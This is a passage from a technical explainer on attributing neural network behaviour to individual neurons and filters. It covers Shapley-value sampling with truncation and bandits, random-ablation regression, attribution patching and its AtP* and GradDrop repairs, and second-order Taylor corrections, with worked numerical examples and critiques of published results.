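With the OR gate min(1, h1 + h2), the first neuron added raises the metric from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each neuron comes first in one of the two orders, so each scores 1/2. With the AND gate h1 × h2, the second neuron gets all the credit, and each again scores 1/2. Shapley values therefore detect both kinds of gate, whereas removal and restoration each miss one, but the scores are the same for both. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, acknowledge that individual contributions cannot show whether two units duplicate each other.

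Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula by its properties. A neuron that never changes the metric, no matter which other neurons are present, scores 0. Two neurons that are interchangeable in every set score the same. If the metric is the sum of two others, each neuron's score is the sum of its scores on those two. The Shapley value is the only score that has these three properties and also satisfies conservation.

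The proof breaks the metric into simple pieces, each equal to 1 when all the neurons in some set R are present and 0 otherwise. The first two properties and conservation require each piece to be split equally among the members of R, and additivity then determines each neuron's total score. The OR gate, for example, is the piece for h1 plus the piece for h2 minus the piece for the pair, so h1 scores 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2. This uniqueness applies to metrics defined on sets, where a neuron is either present or absent. It doesn't rule out integrated gradients, which also uses the values in between.

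### Cutting down the measurements

Ghorbani and Zou's main test case was Inception-v3, a Google network with 17,216 filters that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. They measured the network's accuracy over many images rather than its score for one answer. To remove a filter, they fixed its output at its average over a set of validation images, and they did not retrain the network afterwards. Each measurement used a random batch of 128 images, so removing all the filters one at a time in a single order would take about 2.2 million forward passes, and there are far too many possible orders to try them all.

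They therefore sample orders at random. For each order, they start with the full network and remove the filters one at a time, crediting each filter with the fall in accuracy its removal causes. Averaged over random orders, these credits give the same scores as restoring filters to an empty network.

Removing filters also lets the algorithm stop early. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, the algorithm gives every remaining filter a credit of 0 for that order. Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to reach this threshold, so stopping early skips roughly 90% of the measurements.

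The last saving comes from treating the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which slot machines are worth more coins. Ghorbani and Zou wanted the 100 most important filters and did not need precise scores for the rest. The algorithm keeps a running average and variance of each filter's credits. After t samples, the true value lies within

√(2 ln(2/δ) × variance / t) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1))

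of the average, with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm then samples only those filters whose interval contains the k-th largest estimate, here with k = 100.

Suppose that a network of five filters has an accuracy of 0.80 and that a researcher wants the top two. After nine orders the estimates might look like this (with narrower intervals than the formula would give, to keep the example short):

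| Filter | Estimate | Interval | Sample again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.48 | No, clearly in the top two |
| B | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.28 | Yes |
| C | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.24 | Yes |
| D | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 | No, clearly outside |
| E | 0.01 | −0.07 to 0.09 | No, clearly outside |

The second-largest estimate is 0.20, and only the intervals of B and C contain it. The next random order is C, D, B, A, E. Removing C lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70, so C's new sample is 0.10. The algorithm removes D without recording a sample for it. Accuracy without C and D is 0.69, and removing B lowers it to 0.41, so B's new sample is 0.28. A and E need no measurement. The ten-sample averages are now 0.208 for B and 0.154 for C. If C's interval still extends to 0.23, it contains 0.208, and both filters stay in the next round. If accuracy had dropped below the threshold before B's turn, B's sample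 would have been 0.

B's own interval always contains B's estimate, so B would never leave the pool without some tolerance. Ghorbani and Zou set the tolerance at 0.0001, so the k-th filter stays in the pool until its interval extends no more than 0.0001 either side of its estimate. With their δ of 0.1, the second term of the formula alone takes about 70,000 samples to fall that low. They ran 3,000 orders on Inception-v3, after which the interval still extends at least 0.0023 either side, more than 50 times the average filter's share of the accuracy. The published bounds therefore do not guarantee the Inception-v3 ranking, and the evidence for the ranking has to come from removing the filters.

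### Speed and accuracy of the search

To measure how much sampling the bandit saved, Ghorbani and Zou used SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, which they had trained to classify gender in celebrity photographs. Ordinary sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. With the bandit, most filters needed fewer than 10,000, though a small group ranked near 100th needed many more. The average was 8.7% of the ordinary number, and truncation saved roughly another factor of ten.

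The slow method's figure depends heavily on the formula. With δ = 0.05, as used in this test, even a filter whose credit never varied would need about 86,000 samples to reach the tolerance. Much of the saving therefore comes from not requiring this precision for filters that are clearly unimportant. The saving in forward passes could be smaller than the saving in samples, because each credit is the difference between two accuracies, and consecutive filters in an order can share one of them. This sharing happens less often when the algorithm skips most filters.

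The fast scores had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the slow ones. This is reassuring about estimation error across all the filters, but it doesn't show how many of the top 100 filters the two methods shared. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, found that methods that estimate all Shapley values well are not necessarily good at finding the largest, and vice versa. They suggest counting the overlap with the true top k, which would have been a more direct test here.

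Kolpaczki and colleagues also improve the sampling. Their method draws one random set and measures every player's contribution to that same set, so that luck in the draw affects all the players alike. For two players i and j, the variance of the difference between their samples is

variance of i + variance of j − 2 × covariance of i and j

and sharing the set tends to raise the covariance. A round for n players takes n + 1 evaluations. Applied unchanged to Inception-v3, however, it would waste most of its rounds, because it draws sets of every size with equal probability and about nine in ten would leave a dead network.

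### Removing the top filters

On images not used in the scoring, removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 cut it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters changed nothing. More of the top 100 filters were in the early layers, which detect general features such as colour and texture.

Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter to a single class, using the network's accuracy on that class as the metric and excluding the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 of these filters greatly reduced accuracy on the class and left overall performance intact. For carousels, removing the top 10 lowered accuracy to 20% and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, compared with 64% and 40% for filters chosen by conductance. These percentages come from only 25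 test images, so at 8% the network recognized two of the 25 carousels.

Conductance needed about twice as many filters as Shapley values to reduce overall accuracy by a similar amount. The comparison favours Shapley values because they measure the effect of mean replacement on accuracy, as the test does, whereas conductance explains class scores relative to a baseline image. Ghorbani and Zou report similar running times on 100 machines, 21 hours for Shapley values and 19 for conductance, but they calculated conductance separately for each filter. With the rearrangement by Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, the same 100 images and 50 steps would need only 5,000 gradient evaluations for all the filters together. Ghorbani and Zou count about 45 million forward passes for the Shapley values.

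Training affects how much a network depends on a few units. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches off random filters during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. Its Shapley values were closer to zero, and it withstood the removal of almost half its filters, lowest-scoring first. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters still destroyed its performance. In small digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons, Dixit and colleagues found that removing the top 40 neurons reduced accuracy to chance if training had penalised large weights, but only to 50% if it had not.

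### Repairing a network by removing filters

Filters with negative Shapley values lower the metric, so removing them may improve it. The SqueezeNet gender classifier correctly classified only 54.7% of Black women in PPB, a set of photographs balanced by gender and race. Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters on half of PPB, removed those with the most negative values and tested on the other half. Accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, while accuracy on the original celebrity photographs fell only slightly. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance raised the average to 88.7%.

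They also tried to protect Inception-v3 against adversarial images, in which tiny changes to the pixels make a network give a wrong answer of the attacker's choice. The metric was the attack's success rate minus accuracy on clean images. By additivity, a filter's score is its contribution to the attack minus its contribution to clean accuracy, so filters that contribute more to clean accuracy rank lower. Removing the top 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. When filters were ranked by conductance, the same protection required removing 20 and left clean accuracy at 53.2%.

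These figures come from images that the attacker had designed for the original network, so the protection is narrower than it appears. Ghorbani and Zou concede that an attacker who knows which filters are missing can still fool the repaired network. The success rate of attacks designed on other networks fell by 37% on average.

### Scores measured in damaged networks

Ghorbani and Zou chose mean replacement because it preserves the average signal passed to the next layer. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) had earlier reported that, in image networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, replacing filters with their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing each component with the constant that does the least damage, which gradient descent can approximate.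 By definition, the mean does at least as much damage as this constant. Any extra damage comes from the inserted value, not from losing the component's information, so a filter may score highly partly because inserting its mean disrupts the network. The removal tests on Inception-v3 would not reveal this because they use the same replacement.

In principle, a Shapley value averages a filter's contribution over sets of every size. But in Inception-v3, nearly all the credit comes from networks missing up to about 1,700 filters, because the network stops working when more are removed. Even these networks are far from the intact one whose behaviour the score is supposed to explain.

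This greatly reduces the credit that redundant filters get. Suppose that accuracy holds until a tenth of the filters are gone and then collapses. A filter with no backup gets credit if it is removed in the first tenth of the order, which has a probability of 10%. A filter in a redundant pair gets credit only if both are removed in the first tenth and its partner goes first, which has a probability of 0.5%. It therefore scores a twentieth as much as the filter with no backup, compared with half as much in a two-neuron network. Exact Shapley values would show the same ratio, so truncation isn't the cause.

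### Regression on random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, fix the amount of damage in advance. In ResNet-50, an image network with 22,720 filters, they set the weights of a random 5% of filters to zero and measured the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong one. They repeated this 100,000 times for each image and fitted a linear regression:

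predicted margin = b + sum of w_i over the filters left intact

The coefficient w_i is filter i's score. A filter in a redundant pair scores about a twentieth as much as an irreplaceable filter, because it matters only when its partner is missing, which happens in about 5% of the trials. Shapley values have the same ratio in a network that stops working after losing a tenth of its filters.

Shah and colleagues test whether the scores predict the effect of removing new random sets of filters. For ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for adding up the effects of removing filters one at a time. Conductance had a low correlation. The scores therefore account for about 42% of the variation. A linear formula cannot capture interactions between particular filters, however many trials it uses.

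The scores also depend on the share of filters removed during fitting. Scores fitted with 5% removed better predicted the effects of small removals, while those fitted with 10% removed better predicted the effects of large ones. Shah and colleagues warn that ablation does not really remove a component, since it pushes later activations outside their normal range. They present their scores as predictions of the effects of ablation, a more modest claim than that the scores divide credit fairly.

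The method also works on language models, where Shah and colleagues scored rows of weights rather than filters. For GPT-2 on simple stories, they scored 64,512 rows using 200,000 trials, and the average correlation was 0.85 when they removed 2.5% of the rows. For Microsoft's Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions, with the weights grouped in blocks of ten, the average correlation was 0.66. Kramár and colleagues also use random subsets, to check for neurons that a gradient estimate has missed.

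Like Ghorbani and Zou, they used their scores to repair a biased classifier. A ResNet-50 that identified blond hair was correct for only 47% of blond men, its worst-performing group. Removing 26 filters raised this to 85% but lowered accuracy on the whole test set by 5%. They did not include Shapley values in their comparisons, so it is unclear which method chooses better filters.

### Later uses and the cost in large models

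In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (May 2026), Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang apply the truncated bandit to a network that learns a series of tasks. After each task, they score the filters on that task and freeze the weights of the highest-scoring ones so that later training cannot overwrite them. The other filters remain trainable.

In their tests on CIFAR-100, truncation halved the time needed to score the filters after each task, and adding the bandit halved it again, for a total drop from 5.2 minutes to 1.3. Final accuracy fell only from 54.92% to 54.70%, although the scores varied more than twice as much between runs. This fourfold saving is far below the hundredfold saving that Ghorbani and Zou's two factors of ten imply, but it is a saving in running time rather than samples, and on a different network.

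The benefit for continual learning is less clear. On ten tasks drawn from ImageNet, Vahedifar and colleagues report a lead of 2.88 percentage points over the next-best method that stores no old data. That lead is based on an accuracy of 41.30%, but their comparison of resource use lists 39.42% for the same setting, which would reduce the lead to one point. Their accuracies for the individual tasks also average 39.4%. They report almost no forgetting, yet accuracy on the first CIFAR-100 task fell from 90.0% to 33.5% by the end of the tenth task. They did not test freezing randomly chosen filters, so the experiments do not isolate the contribution of the Shapley values.

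Dixit and colleagues applied Shapley values to a much larger model, the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Each of its layers has eight subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through two of them. They scored the model's 256 experts on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. The intact model scored about 65% on a separate set of school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered that accuracy by 14%, while removing the 40 that contributed most reduced it to zero.

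The scoring used 1,000 random orders and took just under nine days on one A100 graphics card, even with the model's weights compressed to four bits. Each expert contains thousands of neurons, so scoring individual neurons with the same number of orders would take thousands of times as many measurements.

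## Screening every neuron with one backward pass

Shapley values need so many measurements because each one depends on a neuron's contribution to thousands of different damaged networks. Attribution patching estimates only the effect of changing one neuron in an otherwise intact network, but it does so for every neuron at once. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* presented the technique as a fast way to generate hypotheses to check with more rigorous experiments. Kramár and colleagues then systematically compared it with other ways of speeding up activation patching, found two reasons why it misses important components, and addressed both in a version called AtP*.

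### From a Taylor expansion to a score

Suppose a neuron has activation a on the clean prompt and a′ on the contrasting prompt. Let M(v) be the metric on the clean prompt when an experimenter holds the neuron at v and lets the later layers recompute. The exact effect is then M(a′) − M(a), and a Taylor expansion around a gives

M(a′) = M(a) + (a′ − a) × M′(a) + ½ (a′ − a)² × M″(a) + …

Keeping only the slope term leaves the attribution patching formula:

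estimated effect of n = (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂n, with the gradient taken on the clean prompt

The discarded terms are the estimation error, and some later methods use second derivatives to recover the first of them.

One backward pass gives the slopes for every neuron because all the expansions start at the same point, the unmodified clean run. Nanda counts a backward pass as roughly two forward passes, so with the two forward passes that supply a and a′, the procedure takes about as much computation as four forward passes. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as much. For the same model and prompt, there are about 30.7 million neuron positions, so patching each one would take nearly 8 million times as much computation as the procedure.

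When there are many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates, but for the exact effect they average first and then take the absolute value. A neuron that raises the metric on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half therefore has an exact effect of 0 but may get a high estimated score. This error is safer than missing an important neuron, because verification will expose it.

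A straight line is a good approximation for small changes. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the estimates agreed well with activation patching for the outputs of attention heads and for most whole layers. They were poor for the first MLP layer and for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Each layer rescales this total before using it, so a change matters in proportion to its share of the total. A single neuron's share is usually small, so *Attribution Patching* gives some reason to expect better estimates for neurons than for larger components. Kramár and colleagues expect the same.

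A recent failure in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, fits this pattern. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two kinds of patching in this model and reports a correlation of only 0.089, which is not statistically significant. Attribution patching predicted that changing directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative. The paper plots the effects of whole layers, so the result is stronger evidence against using the formula on large components than on neurons.

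### Before or after the nonlinearity

An MLP neuron can be measured either before or after its nonlinear function. The choice doesn't affect activation patching, because replacing the input with its contrasting value also produces the contrasting output. But it can determine whether attribution patching gives the neuron a score at all.

Suppose a neuron's nonlinear function is max(0, z), and its input is −1 on the clean prompt and 3 on the contrasting one, so its output rises from 0 to 3. If the metric always changes by 0.5 per unit of output, the exact effect is 1.5. A score computed at the input multiplies the input's change of 4 by the gradient at −1, where the function is flat, and so gives 0. A score computed at the output multiplies the output's change of 3 by 0.5, which gives the exact effect.

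Kramár and colleagues use the output because the second forward pass has already computed the nonlinear function's value at 3, so they don't need to approximate it. Everything downstream of the neuron is still approximated linearly, and most of the error arises there, according to *When Attribution Patching Lies*.

### Saturated attention

The first class of false negatives in AtP* involves a similar flat region, but in the attention layers. An attention head compares a query computed from the current token with a key computed from each token it can draw on. Each comparison gives a logit, and the softmax turns the logits into weights that add up to 1. When a single key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends.

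Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.998, and the contrasting prompt would lower its logit by 8. The weight would fall to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. But the slope of the curve at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate is a drop of 0.02. That is about 45 times too small, so a query or key with a large effect can rank far too low.

The repair recomputes the softmax and applies the linear approximation only to what comes after it. For a query, the procedure combines the contrasting query with the clean keys, computes the new attention weights, and multiplies the change in each weight by the metric's gradient with respect to that weight:

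estimated effect = Σ over tokens k of (new weight on k − clean weight on k) × ∂M/∂(weight on k)

One computation of the attention layers covers all the queries. Keys are harder because each one affects the attention weights at every later token, and recomputing all those weights separately for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one logit in a softmax leaves the other weights in the same proportions, so the changed token's new weight determines all the rest. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first falls to 0.2, the other two become 0.6 and 0.2. With this shortcut, the time grows with the square of the length, as in ordinary attention, and the full repair for queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

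In Pythia-12B, the largest of the open language models that Kramár and colleagues tested, this repair accounted for most of the improvement among attention components on a question about which country a city is in. The repair does not change the scores of MLP neurons. When a neuron acts by altering a query in a later layer, AtP* still treats that layer's softmax as linear, even if the softmax is saturated. For neurons, AtP* is therefore ordinary attribution patching plus the second repair.

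### Effects that cancel

A neuron can affect the output both directly, through the residual stream alone, and indirectly, through later layers that change their own outputs in response. When the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a modest error in estimating either one can make the estimate of the total effect badly wrong.

Suppose the direct effect is −1.00 and the indirect effect, all of it through one later layer, is +0.90, so the exact total effect is −0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 11%, it gives +0.999 for that part and −0.001 for the total, which is 100 times too small.

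GradDrop, the second repair, breaks up such cancellations by removing one layer at a time from the gradient computation. For each layer, it runs a backward pass in which no gradient flows through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value. With L layers, the final score is

score of n = 1/(L − 1) × Σ over layers ℓ of |estimated effect of n with layer ℓ dropped|

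averaged over the prompt pairs if there are several. The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the neuron's own layer always gives 0.

If the example neuron is in the first layer of a four-layer network and the opposing effect passes through the third layer, the calculation is as follows.

| Layer dropped | Direct part | Indirect part | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the neuron's own) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
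| 2 | −1.000 | +0.999 | −0.001 |
| 3 | −1.000 | 0 | −1.000 |
| 4 | −1.000 | +0.999 | −0.001 |

The absolute values add up to 1.002, and dividing by 3 gives a score of 0.334. This is more than three times the exact effect, so the score can't be used to estimate the effect's size, but it ranks the neuron high enough for someone to measure it. The increase is smaller in a deeper network. With 41 layers and the same single opposing layer, the score would be 0.026, about a quarter of the exact effect but still 26 times the plain estimate.

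GradDrop barely changes the estimates for most neurons, because most of the later layers it drops have little influence on a given neuron's effect. It adds up to L backward passes per prompt pair, or (L + 1)/2 if intermediate results are reused.

On the city question, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the largest false negatives among Pythia-12B's neurons. Kramár and colleagues highlight three of these and check whether cancellation was the cause by dividing each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The ratios for two of them were 5.35 and 12.2, against a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect, so later layers were cancelling most of these two neurons' direct effects. The third neuron had no direct effect. Cancellation between two indirect routes could still explain it, but the ratio can't confirm that.

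### What it takes to find the largest effects

Kramár and colleagues judge a method by how much computation it takes to find the K components with the largest exact effects. Their metric, the cost of verified recall, counts all forward passes used for estimation and verification until all K have been measured.

Suppose the neurons with the three largest effects are 1st, 2nd and 40th in the estimated ranking. After computing the estimates, finding the top two takes two measurements, and finding the top three takes 40. With a perfect ranking, finding the K neurons with the largest effects would take exactly K measurements. The number of measurements depends on whichever of those K neurons is lowest in the estimated ranking, so this measure is very sensitive to false negatives and almost unaffected by how accurate the scores are otherwise.

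To compare methods with one number, Kramár and colleagues average the compute each method needs over all values of K on a logarithmic scale and divide by the compute a perfect ranking would need, so the ideal result is 1. Each K has a weight of 1/K, so the top ten components count for about as much as the next ninety.

Calculating any of this requires the exact effect of every component, so it is possible only in experiments small enough for exhaustive patching.

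### Testing neurons one at a time or in groups

The simplest alternative to a gradient is to patch neurons in random order. On a single prompt pair, this means patching half the network on average to find the neuron with the largest effect. With many pairs, a better version patches each unmeasured neuron on one more pair, fully measures those with the largest average effect so far, and repeats. This works well only if a neuron's effect shows up on many of the pairs.

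The other alternatives patch many neurons together and infer each neuron's contribution. They all assume approximate additivity, meaning that the effect of patching a set of neurons is close to the sum of the effects of patching each one separately.

Subset sampling draws random sets, including each neuron with a small probability p, and measures each set's effect. A neuron's score is

average effect of the sets that contain n − average effect of the sets that do not

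The experiment resembles the random ablations of Shah and colleagues but uses a difference of averages instead of a regression. If effects are additive, the other neurons' contributions cancel out on average and the score is an unbiased estimate of n's exact effect. If pairs of neurons interact, the score is off by p times the sum of n's interactions. For the two redundant neurons in the metric min(1, h1 + h2), the interaction is −1, which is their entire joint effect. With p = 0.01, each neuron gets an expected score of −0.01. This is an error relative to the exact single effect of 0, but it also weakly reflects the redundancy, which measuring neurons one at a time misses entirely. Kramár and colleagues used probabilities of 1% and 3% because they found that larger ones consistently did worse.

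The blocks method divides the neurons into fixed random blocks, patches each block once, and then measures individual neurons, starting with those in the block that had the largest effect. Larger blocks take fewer runs to test but more runs to search. With a million neurons in blocks of 250, a researcher needs 4,000 runs to test every block, then up to 250 more to search each promising one. Blocks of 20 take 50,000 runs to test, but at most 20 more to search each one. Kramár and colleagues tried sizes from 2 to 250.

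Hierarchical search avoids this choice by nesting blocks inside larger ones. It splits the most promising block into three, tests the parts, and continues with whichever untested block has the highest priority. If only one neuron in a million had any effect, finding it would take about 3 × log₃(1,000,000), or 38, forward passes. In this idealised case, splitting into B parts takes about B × log_B(N) passes for N neurons. Three is the best choice because this number is smallest when B is close to 2.72.

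Fixed groups can hide important neurons even when effects are perfectly additive. If one neuron raises the metric by 0.5 and another in the same block lowers it by 0.5, the block's total is 0 and both neurons are measured last. This is a search error, since measuring either neuron on its own would reveal its effect. Subset sampling is less prone to this error because it draws new groups every time. It also scales better to many prompts, since each sample can use a different prompt pair, whereas the block methods have to patch every block on every pair.

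### The comparison on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues ran these methods on Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They used the negative log probability as their metric. This is probably a harder test of attribution patching than a difference in logits, which is linear in the final logits and so closer to what the formula assumes. They scored attention components and MLP neurons separately, and treated each token position as a separate candidate.

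The settings ranged from a narrow contrast to an arbitrary one. In the city question, the model had to complete "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain", and the contrasting prompt was about Beijing and China. The random pair was two unrelated fragments of ordinary text, one about a festival and the other about rules and regulations. The table lists each setting with the version of attribution patching suggested as probably best for it.

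| Prompts | Prompt pairs | Components | Suggested version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country of a city | 1 | Neurons | AtP* |
| Who was given the drink | 1 | Attention | AtP* |
| Unrelated text | 1 | Both | AtP* |
| "A" or "an" before a noun | 100 | Neurons | Plain attribution patching |
| Who was given the drink, with six names | 120 | Attention | Attention repair, no GradDrop |

Plain attribution patching found the largest effects with far less computation than random order, subset sampling or either kind of block search, and AtP* improved on it. AtP* left few false negatives. Finding 90% of the top components took less computation than finding all of them, because the search could stop before reaching the few that the ranking had placed far too low.

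The unrelated text is the most informative of these settings. A narrow contrast changes only a few things inside the network, which might make a linear approximation look better than it usually is. Swapping in activations from an unrelated sentence is much less targeted, yet attribution patching was only somewhat less effective there. This is tentative evidence, from a single pair of short prompts, that attribution patching doesn't depend on a carefully chosen contrast.

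Changing the metric also made little difference, but AtP*'s rankings for the drink question were notably worse when Kramár and colleagues reversed the experiment, evaluating them against the effects of restoring clean activations on the contrasting prompt. They had no satisfactory explanation. Nanda originally used attribution patching in this direction, so the Pythia results do not show that the formula works well however it is applied. The comparison also covers only ranks. Kramár and colleagues present no evidence about how close the estimates are to the exact sizes of the effects, reasoning that anyone who needs the size of an important effect can measure it.

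### When GradDrop repays its cost

GradDrop adds a fixed amount of computation before the search begins, and it saves measurements later only if an important neuron would otherwise have been missed. In a network of 40 layers, it needs about 20 extra backward passes when intermediate results are reused, which is roughly 41 forward passes by Nanda's count. If it moves an important neuron from 50,000th place to 500th, it saves 49,500 measurements in a search that continues until it reaches that neuron.

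Averages over all values of K therefore make GradDrop look bad. The weighting by 1/K gives short searches a lot of influence, and a researcher who wants only the ten largest effects might use more computation on the extra backward passes than on all the measurements. Someone who plans to measure a thousand neurons anyway would hardly notice the extra computation. On overall relative cost, the version with only the attention repair did better than AtP*, even where GradDrop helped find neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked very low.

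There is less reason to use GradDrop when scores are averaged over many prompt pairs. Whether a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel depends on the prompt pair, so a neuron that scores near zero on one pair will often get a reasonable score on another. Averaging over 100 pairs therefore keeps the neuron from being missed without any extra backward passes, while GradDrop needs extra passes for every pair.

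More recent measurements suggest that the benefit can be negligible even on single prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested GradDrop in October 2026 on the MLP neurons of Google's Gemma-2-9B. They ranked the 14,336 neurons in a layer, measured the exact effects of about 256 top-ranked neurons, and kept the estimates for the rest. The error in the table is the sum of absolute errors over all neurons divided by the sum of absolute exact effects, averaged over 30 groups of prompts and three layers.

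| Task | Error with no measurements | Plain ranking: error | Plain ranking: seconds per layer | GradDrop ranking: error | GradDrop ranking: seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object | 1.474% | 1.292% | 2.61 | 1.286% | 3.46 |
| Completing facts | 1.828% | 1.725% | 1.29 | 1.721% | 2.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.404% | 0.909% | 1.67 | 0.898% | 2.62 |

GradDrop reduced the error by about a hundredth of a percentage point and made the procedure between 33% and 109% slower. Average error is a poor test of a method designed to correct the ranking of a few neurons, since one neuron in 14,336 can hardly affect it. But in the larger set of 100 prompt groups, the plain ranking already recovered nearly all of the ten largest effects in each layer, so GradDrop had little left to correct. The metric was a difference in logits, which may have suited the linear estimates.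 They might do less well with the log probabilities used on Pythia.

In the same experiments, a couple of hundred verification measurements were enough to find the top ten neurons in a layer, but reducing the overall error to 0.5% took many more. It took 8,128 measurements on the first task, 9,904 on the second and 5,472 on the third, or between 38% and 69% of the layer. The remaining error is spread over thousands of neurons with small effects, and measuring one neuron removes only its own share. Zhang and colleagues therefore learned corrections that apply to many neurons at once.

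### A bound on the largest missed effect

Even with both repairs, an important component can still rank below the point where a researcher stops measuring. Kramár and colleagues therefore also use subset sampling to put an upper limit on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024 in the AtP* ranking.

For each of these components, subset sampling provides the average effect of the sets that contain it, the average effect of the sets that don't, and the spread and number of samples in each group. To test whether the component could have an effect as large as some threshold θ, they compute

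t = (θ − |difference between the averages|) / standard error of the difference

This is Welch's t-test, a standard way to compare the averages of two samples whose spreads may differ. If t is large enough, an effect of θ or more is implausible. The test is run on every component outside the top 1,024, and the bound is the smallest θ that it rules out for all of them at the chosen confidence level.

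Suppose that 10,000 samples with p = 0.01 include a certain neuron 100 times, that the average measured effects with and without the neuron differ by 0.02, and that the standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups. The standard error is then about 0.05, and the neuron's effect is below roughly 0.14 at 99% confidence. Sampling uncertainty accounts for about 0.12 of that limit. Four times as many samples would halve the standard error and lower the limit to about 0.08.

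The test doesn't need a stricter standard for each neuron, although testing hundreds of thousands of them would normally require one because some would pass by luck. The conclusion that no neuron has an effect of θ or more can be wrong only if a neuron with such an effect happens to look harmless, and the test already limits the probability of that for each neuron. The large number of neurons does make the bound looser, because the neuron with the unluckiest result sets it.

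Kramár and colleagues calculated bounds at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence for Pythia-12B. In one example with a large false negative, the bound settled near that component's true effect fairly early. In another, with many prompts and no large false negative, the bound kept falling as samples accumulated. The method is most attractive in the second case. With 100 prompt pairs, verifying the top 1,024 components takes 102,400 forward passes. Each sample for the bound takes only one patched pass on one randomly chosen pair, so the bound adds relatively little to the total.

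The confidence levels depend on two assumptions. The first is that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed and not skewed, which Kramár and colleagues found to be generally true on inspection. They suggest that a bootstrap test, which resamples the measurements instead of assuming a distribution, might be more reliable but would take more computation. The second is that the samples are approximately unbiased, which again requires the neurons' effects to be roughly additive. For example, if a neuron's exact effect is 0.10 but its interactions with other neurons add up to −9, its expected score is 0.01 when p is 0.01. Enough samples would then produce a confident bound well below the neuron's true effect.

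Even when both assumptions hold, the bound covers only the effect of patching a single neuron alone. Two perfectly redundant neurons can therefore both stay outside the top 1,024 without violating the bound.

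## Correcting the estimates with second derivatives

Verification replaces doubtful estimates with measurements. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang instead try to improve the estimates. Their correction restores the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which attribution patching discards, to account for how the slope changes.

### Splitting the error

Let δ be the change from a neuron's clean activation a to its contrasting value a′. The estimation error then has two parts:

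estimation error = ½ M″(a) δ² + remainder

M″(a), the second derivative, is the rate at which the slope changes at the starting point. Adding the quadratic term to the estimate leaves only the remainder as error. If this error is still too large, a researcher can divide δ into K equal steps and recompute the slope and second derivative at the start of each step.

Suppose the metric is M(a) = a³ and a goes from 1 to 2. The slope is 3a² and the second derivative is 6a.

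| Method | Calculation | Estimated change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2³ − 1³ | 7 | 0 |
| First order (attribution patching) | 3 × 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second order, one step | 3 + ½ × 6 × 1² | 6 | 1 |
| Second order, two steps | (1.5 + 0.75) + (3.375 + 1.125) | 6.75 | 0.25 |

The second of the two steps starts at a = 1.5, where the slope is 6.75 and the second derivative is 9. Doubling the number of steps reduces the error to a quarter, as it generally does for smooth metrics. If the second derivative changes at a rate of at most L along the path, the error is at most L|δ|³/6 for one step and L|δ|³/(6K²) for K steps. In the example L is 6, so the bounds are 1 for one step and 0.25 for two, which exactly equal the errors in the table.

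L isn't known in advance, so Zhang and Wang estimated it by computing second derivatives at three points along each path. The resulting limit held for 82% of the combinations of attention head and prompt in GPT-2 and 95% in Google's Gemma-2-2B. It can fail because three points may miss the place where the second derivative changes fastest.

The theory also requires a smooth metric. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small change can send a token to a different expert, which makes the metric jump. Derivatives on either side of the jump do not capture it. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) therefore includes a 20-step version of the correction to test whether a finer grid fixes the errors that arise when routing can change.

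Even with a smooth metric, a single second-order step can make an estimate worse. If M(a) = a/(1 + a) and a goes from 0 to 3, the true change is 0.75. The first-order estimate is 3, because it uses the initial slope of 1 over the whole range, although the curve levels off. The second derivative starts at −2, so the corrected estimate is 3 − 9 = −6, which has the wrong sign and three times the error. Splitting the change into five equal second-order steps gives 0.58.

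### Second derivatives without the full matrix

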